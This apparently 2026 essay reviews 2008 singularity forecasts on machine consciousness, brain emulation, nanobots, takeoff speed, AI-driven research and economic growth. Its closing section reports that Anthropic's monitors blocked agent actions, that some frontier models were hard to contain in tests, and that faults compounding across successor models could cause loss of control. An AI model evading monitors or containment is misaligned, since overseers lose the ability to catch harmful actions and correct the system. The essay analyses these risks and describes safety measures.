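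Koch and Tononi based the test on integrated information theory, which Tononi had developed. It says that a system is conscious to the degree that it generates more information as a whole than its parts generate separately. A camera sensor with a million light detectors, each either on or off, can be in 2^1,000,000 states. That is a vast amount of information, but no detector affects any other, so you could cut the chip into a million pieces and each would work as before. Its integrated information, written Φ (phi), is therefore zero, according to Tononi's sidebar in IEEE Spectrum. A person can't split an experience this way, for example by seeing the colours of a scene without its shapes. The cerebellum has more neurons than any other part of the brain, yet damage to it leaves consciousness intact. The theory attributes this to how little the cerebellum's modules interact.

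Tononi and Koch do not conclude from the theory that today's models are conscious. In *Consciousness* (2014), they wrote that digital computers would experience next to nothing even if they ran faithful simulations of the human brain. In the theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a machine affect one another, and a program doesn't change the wiring of the chip that runs it. Each transistor in an ordinary computer interacts with only a few others, so the hardware breaks up into small fragments with very little Φ, whatever the software does. A chip with physical connections like the brain's might be different.

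Koch had changed his mind about this. In a 2008 sidebar on quantum computers, he thought classical computers would probably be enough to emulate brain functions, "including consciousness." In *Proust among the Machines* (Koch, 2019), he expected computers to approach human-level intelligence within our lifetimes and treated experience as a separate matter.

The test has to be abandoned, because under the theory itself two machines could give identical answers and have completely different values of Φ. Even if every conscious system of the right kind could describe pictures well, it wouldn't follow that everything that describes pictures well is conscious. The test also requires the machine to give a description, although the rest of the 2008 essay argues at length that consciousness doesn't require language.

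The theory may still be wrong. Tononi admitted that Φ could be calculated only for very simple systems, so nobody can check its value for a brain or a data centre. Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a plain grid of simple logic gates could have more Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Most people would take that as a reason to reject the theory. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment on 256 people that tested the theory against its main rival, and the results challenged important parts of both.

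Koch and Tononi's forecast that engineers will eventually create consciousness can't be checked for now. The machine they described more or less exists, but they have good reasons not to accept it as proof of consciousness.

### Did AI need the brain?

Many of the sceptics shared Kurzweil's assumption that the way to reach human-level AI was to reverse-engineer the brain, but they argued that this wasn't feasible.

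John Horgan thought the obstacle was the neural code, the rules that turn the firing of nerve cells into perceptions, memories and intentions. For example, the firing patterns 010101 and 100011 each contain three spikes, so they carry the same message if only the rate of firing matters, but different messages if the timing matters. Other proposed codes involve large groups of neurons firing together, or single neurons that respond to one particular person. Horgan wrote in *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, a Scientific American update of his 2008 essay, that neuroscientists still had no idea what the code was.

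They still don't have a general answer in 2026, so Horgan was right about the brain. But nobody needed the neural code to build a language model. AI did borrow from neuroscience, as Brooks points out. The network design that transformed image recognition goes back to work by Kunihiko Fukushima in the 1970s, which took a useful hint about architecture from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of vision in cats and monkeys.

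More recently, AI has contributed a lot to brain science. For her 2008 article, Sally Adee visited Janelia Farm, a research campus in Virginia where Gerry Rubin's scientists were mapping the fruit fly's brain. In IEEE Spectrum, Rubin called solving the fly brain a 20-year problem, after which science would be "one-fifth of the way to understanding the human mind." According to Janelia, he also estimated that mapping the wiring alone would take 250 people two decades if they traced every connection by hand.

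Researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fly's brain in October 2024, only 16 years after Adee's article. Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal's brain* shows its nearly 140,000 neurons in three dimensions. According to Fortune (2023), tracing them by hand would have taken about 2,000 years of work, but AI cut this to about 30 years, and people spent much of that time making almost 3 million corrections to the AI's tracing. In 2025 another team mapped a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord.

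A wiring map doesn't explain how a brain works, though. Koch and Tononi gave the example of a roundworm with 302 neurons, whose wiring scientists had mapped by 1986. No working model of its nervous system existed in 2008, and no model reproduces all of its behaviour now. Researchers have made more progress with the fly in some ways. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model from the fly map, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. Rubin's forecast runs until 2028, so it is still open, though the map was finished in time. His "one-fifth" can't be checked. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

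Robin Hanson's proposal avoids Horgan's objection. He thought whole brain emulation was the best route to human-level machines within a century. It requires a sufficiently detailed scan, a model of how each type of brain cell responds to its inputs, and a big enough computer. Nobody would have to crack the neural code, just as you can copy a book in a language you can't read. David Adler, a microscope researcher whom Adee interviewed, didn't see the brain's biology as an obstacle either. He said "the fact that it's made out of meat is a red herring," in the passage that Boing Boing's *Reverse engineering the brain, IEEE Spectrum article* (2008) reproduced.

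Brain emulation could still happen by 2108, but it no longer looks like the best route to AI. Models trained on text and images are already doing research mathematics, while emulation researchers are still working on flies and worms. Emulation remains the obvious route to uploading a particular person, because a language model trained on many people's writing doesn't copy an individual brain.

In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, Richard Jones argues that even a perfect wiring diagram would be far from enough to simulate a brain. Living things process information with molecules, he says, so a true simulation would have to work at the molecular scale, far beyond any foreseeable computer. That may be too strict, since engineers simulate the weather without tracking each molecule of air, and Shiu's crude model of the fly got a good deal right. But a model with enough detail to predict how a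 fly feeds could easily leave out whatever makes one person's memories different from another's.

Then there is the problem of the scan. Kurzweil wanted tiny robots in the bloodstream to read out the brain's state, as Jones explains in *The slow road to digital matter*. The idea owes much to the engineer Eric Drexler, who imagined molecular machines with rigid gears and motors that could place atoms wherever a designer wanted. Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, used the example of building a pancreas. It has at least 80 billion cells with about 10¹⁴ atoms each:

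*8 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁴ = 8 × 10²⁴ atoms*

A machine that placed one atom per second would need about 250 million billion years. To solve this, Drexler proposed having the machines build more machines, or running countless tiny production lines at once.

Jones's deeper objection is that machinery designed like a car engine doesn't suit the inside of a body. At that scale, water is effectively thick and sticky, molecules constantly batter everything, and proteins cling to surfaces. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who want to build such robots, replied that the gears would sit inside sealed housings. Jones answered in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity* that you can seal a computer chip because only electrical signals have to get in and out, but a medical nanobot has to exchange molecules with its surroundings. He had seen no convincing design for a port that would let the right molecules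 through and keep everything else out. He admitted that none of this proves nanobots impossible.

Jones also checked the sources for Kurzweil's prediction that nanobots would provide fully immersive virtual reality by 2030. Kurzweil had cited an experiment as evidence that transistors can communicate with neurons without touching them, but the neurons in it had to grow directly on the chip. He had also cited a paper as evidence of communication through tiny crystals called quantum dots. That paper only showed how to attach the dots to neurons. With just over three years to go, nothing like Kurzweil's nanobots exists.

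Jones predicted that nanotechnology would not bring the transhumanist "rapture" within a century, so his forecast is still open. So far he has been right about the kind of nanotechnology that works in the body. He expected soft, self-assembling particles that deliver drugs, and since 2020 people have received billions of doses of Covid vaccines that carry genetic instructions in tiny droplets of fat.

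## Has the predicted runaway in intelligence and economic growth begun?

In his closing essay for the 2008 issue, Vernor Vinge kept the four routes to superhuman intelligence from his 1993 talk: AI, closer links between people and computers, biological improvement of the brain, and large networks together with their users. He added a fifth, the network of small processors embedded in everyday objects, which he called Digital Gaia. He expected some combination of the five to produce superhuman intelligence, still by 2030 unless a catastrophe intervened.

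AI has advanced the most by far. People and computers have also become more closely linked, roughly as Vinge described. He imagined someone whose display combined internet search with mathematical software. A chatbot on a phone now does much of that, though it doesn't make its user superhuman. He also thought that drugs for the intellect might soon be a bigger problem than drugs in sport, but no drug yet makes anyone much cleverer.

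Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same schedule and argued that the number of different projects was one of the strongest reasons to expect success. Meeting his deadline now depends almost entirely on AI. The deadline is four years away, so the forecast is still open.

### Hours or decades?

Vinge expected a hard takeoff. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his scenario, in which a research group tries variations on its general theory until one experiment works, and the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours." He thought this was possible partly because of the speed of malicious code such as the Slammer worm, which infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes in January 2003. He also cited the rise of early humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster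 than other animals could.

Neither example supports his timescale of hours. Slammer spread quickly because it copied itself unchanged, and copying a program is much easier than improving it. A finished AI model can also be copied quickly to thousands of machines, but training a better one takes weeks or months in a data centre. Humans took many thousands of years to outpace other animals. That comparison supports the claim that a more intelligent species changes the world faster, but it is little help in estimating how fast.

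By 2010 Vinge preferred to compare the coming era to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years. He thought the coming era might bring as much change in decades.

Rodney Brooks rejected the idea of a sudden singularity. He expected ordinary economic and social forces to make machines more intelligent generation by generation, and wrote that the singularity "will be a period, not an event." Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) calls this a soft takeoff, one that takes years, perhaps with people still arguing about when it began and ended.

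Brooks's description fits the years since 2008 well. AI improved through a long series of models, and companies sold each one to pay for the next. But this doesn't rule out a hard takeoff later, because Vinge's story doesn't require anything dramatic to happen before the experiment that works.

### Nordmann's objection to the curves

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought the whole argument for the singularity rested on extending lines on graphs. He wrote that Moore's law had lasted partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep to it. But believers in the singularity, he argued, extended it indefinitely and applied it to biology and the study of the mind, where no such plan existed.

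Nordmann's best example was devices that link brains to computers. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer by thought, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that making this easier required far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

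He was right about the date. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported an implant that let a paralysed woman communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Had the rate grown twentyfold every four years, it would have matched speech by about 2013.

Nordmann also denied that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, while he had mainly seen computers improve. The comparison depends on which inventions one counts. Even if it is right, Vinge's argument requires a machine that can improve its successor, not a long history of acceleration.

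Vinge agreed that using trends for outright forecasts was "asking for embarrassment." He said only that trends in computer hardware and in life's growing complexity made the singularity possible. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves his 2030 date with little support, since he had derived it from the hardware trend.

Some curves have held up since. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI, tracks the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long a person would need. This length used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model managed tasks of about four minutes. Doubling every four months would bring that to about 17 hours by November 2026, and the best models now often finish software tasks that take a person a day or more.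 Extrapolation worked here because the curve measured the ability being predicted. A direct measure isn't always enough, though, because Nordmann's brain-interface enthusiasts also had one.

### How much AI research does AI do?

A runaway requires machines to design better machines, and AI companies have begun to measure how much of that work their models do. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

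IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that the AI did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The obvious weakness of this method is that a Claude model rated Claude's own role.

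OpenAI instead tested whether its agents could finish a task without help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still considers people central to the work.

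These are large changes for half a year, but a rising share of the work is not the same as a runaway. If AI takes over a fraction *s* of a project and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed, the project speeds up by

*1 / (1 − s)*

With *s* at 26%, the speedup is only a factor of 1.35. Even at 50%, the project goes just twice as fast, because the human half still takes as long as before. The figure for Anthropic could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the tasks it doesn't lead, or lower, since Claude's own work takes time. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe it was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

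The speedup looks much larger when measured by code output. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reported that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Research has not sped up nearly that much, since a runaway would then be obvious.

What matters for a runaway is whether each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Suppose the first step takes a year and each later step of the same size takes a fraction *q* of the time of the one before. If *q* is 0.8, infinitely many steps fit into

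*1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 years*

Physical limits would take effect long before infinity, but this is the pattern Good had in mind. If *q* is 1, progress continues at a steady pace, however much of the work machines do. If the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, *q* is above 1 and progress slows.

To estimate *q*, a company would have to hold its chips and staff fixed and measure how long each successive improvement took. For example, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was improving sixfold a year, which halves the computation needed for a given result about every four and a half months. In a runaway, that interval would shrink to three months, then two, and keep shrinking as AI did more of the research.

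METR's doubling time fell from seven months to four, which is probably the best evidence for a runaway so far. But companies were also buying far more chips at the same time, so they might have sped up without any help from AI. A single drop is also weak evidence of a pattern.

Another measure is whether AI can choose what to work on. Anthropic examined difficult points in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. An AI that chose well and also ran the experiments would take over much of the work that researchers still do, though the experiments would still need computing power.

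Machines now help to design machines, as Good expected, but no published measurement shows this process accelerating itself. Jeff Hawkins's prediction that a runaway will never happen has held so far, though no amount of elapsed time can confirm it.

### Hanson's arithmetic

Robin Hanson's forecast doesn't need a runaway in intelligence. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that machines merely as capable as people would be enough to make the economy grow far faster than ever before. His evidence was that growth had sped up suddenly twice already:

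| Era | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | About 900 years | 7 | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 | About 60-fold |

For hunters and early farmers he used population as a stand-in for output, because people lived close to subsistence. If a third jump resembled the other two, he wrote, the economy would soon double every "week to a month." The arithmetic doesn't give that result:

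*15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months*

*15 years ÷ 250 = 3 weeks*

The explanation seems to lie in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). The preferred model in the May 2000 version treats the industrial revolution as unfinished, with growth still approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years. Applying the earlier speed-ups to 6.3 years gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 gives about five weeks, and dividing it by 250 gives about nine days, which is close to the printed range. But the 60-fold jump from farming to industry assumes a 15-year doubling time. With 6.3 years, that jump was more than 140-fold.

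Hanson's date has a similar problem. Animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, so he allowed the industrial economy 16 doublings too and expected the next jump by around 2075. But six more doublings of 15 years each would end in 2098. His 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which the programmer Hal Finney (2004) shared on a mailing list, allowed seventy years for the seven remaining doublings. That gives 2074, but at ten years per doubling, which is between the two doubling times.

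The longer paper shows how uncertain any such date is. Comparing the industrial era with brain growth gives 2072 or 2120, depending on how one counts the doublings. Hanson also tested his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The simpler one predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

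Growth has also been far slower than the preferred model predicted. The model has the new industrial mode overtaking the old one in 2020, when total growth should have been the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. According to David Roodman at Open Philanthropy, world output took 19 years to double up to 2019, longer than the 15-year doubling time Hanson started from. At the recent growth rate of a little over 3% a year, output doubles about every 22 years.

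The bigger weakness is that two jumps are very few to generalize from, and economists must guess at prehistoric output. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, one modeller of long-run growth doubted that fancy mathematics gave more insight than verbal debate when the data were so bad. Hanson himself became more careful. His May 2000 draft said the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, while the later version quoted in *A note on historical economic growth* says it "could see" one.

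### Why human-level machines might speed up growth

Hanson also had an argument that doesn't rely on prehistory. He pictured human tasks as a landscape, with the ones people do best on high ground and the ones machines do best under the sea. As machines get cheaper or better, the water rises. Machines replace people at the newly flooded tasks, which lowers wages, but they also make the remaining human tasks more valuable, which raises wages. For example, mass-produced cars ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of car designers.

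So far the second effect had mostly been stronger. But if machines reached a point where many jobs were about equally hard to automate, a small further improvement would let them take over a huge number of jobs at once. Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Factories can produce machine workers much faster than parents can raise human ones, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would start to fall as quickly as the cost of computing. And with more computers in use, people would find ways to improve them even faster.

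In Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a simple model puts numbers on this. It gives the growth rate of the economy as

*g = (a + hn + mp) / (1 − k − m)*

Here *a* is the growth of general technology (1% a year), *n* is population growth (1.5%), and *p* is how quickly computers get cheaper (about 35%, a halving every two years). The other letters are the weights of human labour (*h*), computers (*m*) and all other capital (*k*) in production. With *h* at 0.25, *m* at 0.02 and *k* at 0.5, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. If machines take over all the labour, *h* falls to zero and *m* rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

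Jobs that only people can do would slow growth, but if they kept a fifth of labour's weight in the formula, the doubling time would still be only 27 months. The formula also implies that replacing a tenth of human labour with computers would raise growth from 4.3% to about 6.4%. No such rise has appeared, so either AI has replaced much less than a tenth of labour or the model overstates the effect of replacing it.

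Part of the answer is that the water hasn't reached a plateau. Hanson expected one because he thought the cheapest intelligent machines would be emulated human brains, with strengths and weaknesses much like ours. Today's AI is far more uneven. It can prove theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, but it still fails at most tasks in one branch of programming and needs a robot to load a dishwasher.

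The economists Trammell and Korinek offer another reason, finding that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth. Automating research alone would speed up the transformation but might not bring it about. AI companies have so far made much more progress on automating research than on automating factories.

### Growth and jobs in 2026

Hanson's 2004 essay describes what the start of a takeoff in growth would look like. In his scenario, world growth is 6% in 2040 and rises in 2041 by no more than a typical fluctuation of half a percentage point. In 2042 it reaches 8%, which is out of the ordinary, and over the next four years it climbs to 14%, 50%, 150% and 500%. World growth today is about 3%, which shows no sign of this. But in his model the new kind of growth appears first in a small part of the economy, so the world total would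 be among the last places it showed up.

One candidate for the start of the runaway is the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that both were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. OpenAI's annual revenue rate tripled in a year to over $40 billion. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, though *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that its quarterly growth had fallen from 144% to 47%. Together the two companies take in roughly a thousandth of world output. If that share tripled every year, it would exceed the whole economy in under seven years, so the growth must either slow or change the economy completely. Hanson writes in his own paper that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down.

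The evidence on jobs fits gradual change better than sudden change. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts, mostly because employers never hired people in the first place. The researchers named AI as a possible cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers. In Canada, however, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). AI may well be keeping some young people from getting their first job, but machines are not replacing workers on nearly the scale that Hanson's growth rates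 require.

His forecast of a new era by 2075 therefore remains open. His predicted economic doubling time of "a week to a month" doesn't follow from the figures he printed, and the model that best explains it has already overestimated growth.

### Would the machines be dangerous?

Brooks told readers not to fear intelligent machines, because people would put the same technology into their own heads and bodies and so "will always be a step ahead." Instead, AI has advanced in data centres, while brain implants remain medical devices for a small number of patients. Someone who uses a chatbot has merged with it only in a very loose sense, and gains no special ability to check what it is doing. Vinge doubted that merging would be safe even if it worked. He said in 2010 that it might be dangerous for people to suddenly become much more intelligent, because "we humans are naturally bloody-minded."

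Hanson accepted that machines might be selfish or even malevolent, but he thought that robots well integrated into the economy were unlikely to exterminate people. He argued that short people trade with tall people, befriend them and marry them, and so don't conspire to murder them, whereas wars happen between largely separate nations and ethnic groups.

This is too comforting. Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda shared a language, lived in the same villages and often married one another, but that did not prevent the genocide of 1994. Hanson was also thinking of copies of human minds, which would presumably keep some human attachments. Nobody has shown that the same is true of systems like Claude or GPT. Integration also gives a machine access to things it could damage. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, and IT之家 reports that its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000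 of them, or more than 20,000 actions. A blocked action needn't be malicious, but someone has to catch the harmful ones.

Hanson was more worried about income. He warned in 2004 that if wages fell along with the price of machines, shareholders could become very rich while people with only their labour to sell "could die of starvation." They might also have too little time to prepare if they waited until the takeoff was obvious.

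People inside the AI companies are now more worried about control than either man was in 2008. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, some of which have been hard to contain in tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic is concerned that in a runaway, rare faults might compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

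The fears of unnamed employees are hard to weigh, and a company may have commercial reasons to describe its products as frighteningly powerful. Delaying a product is more persuasive because it costs money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay may achieve little by itself. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.
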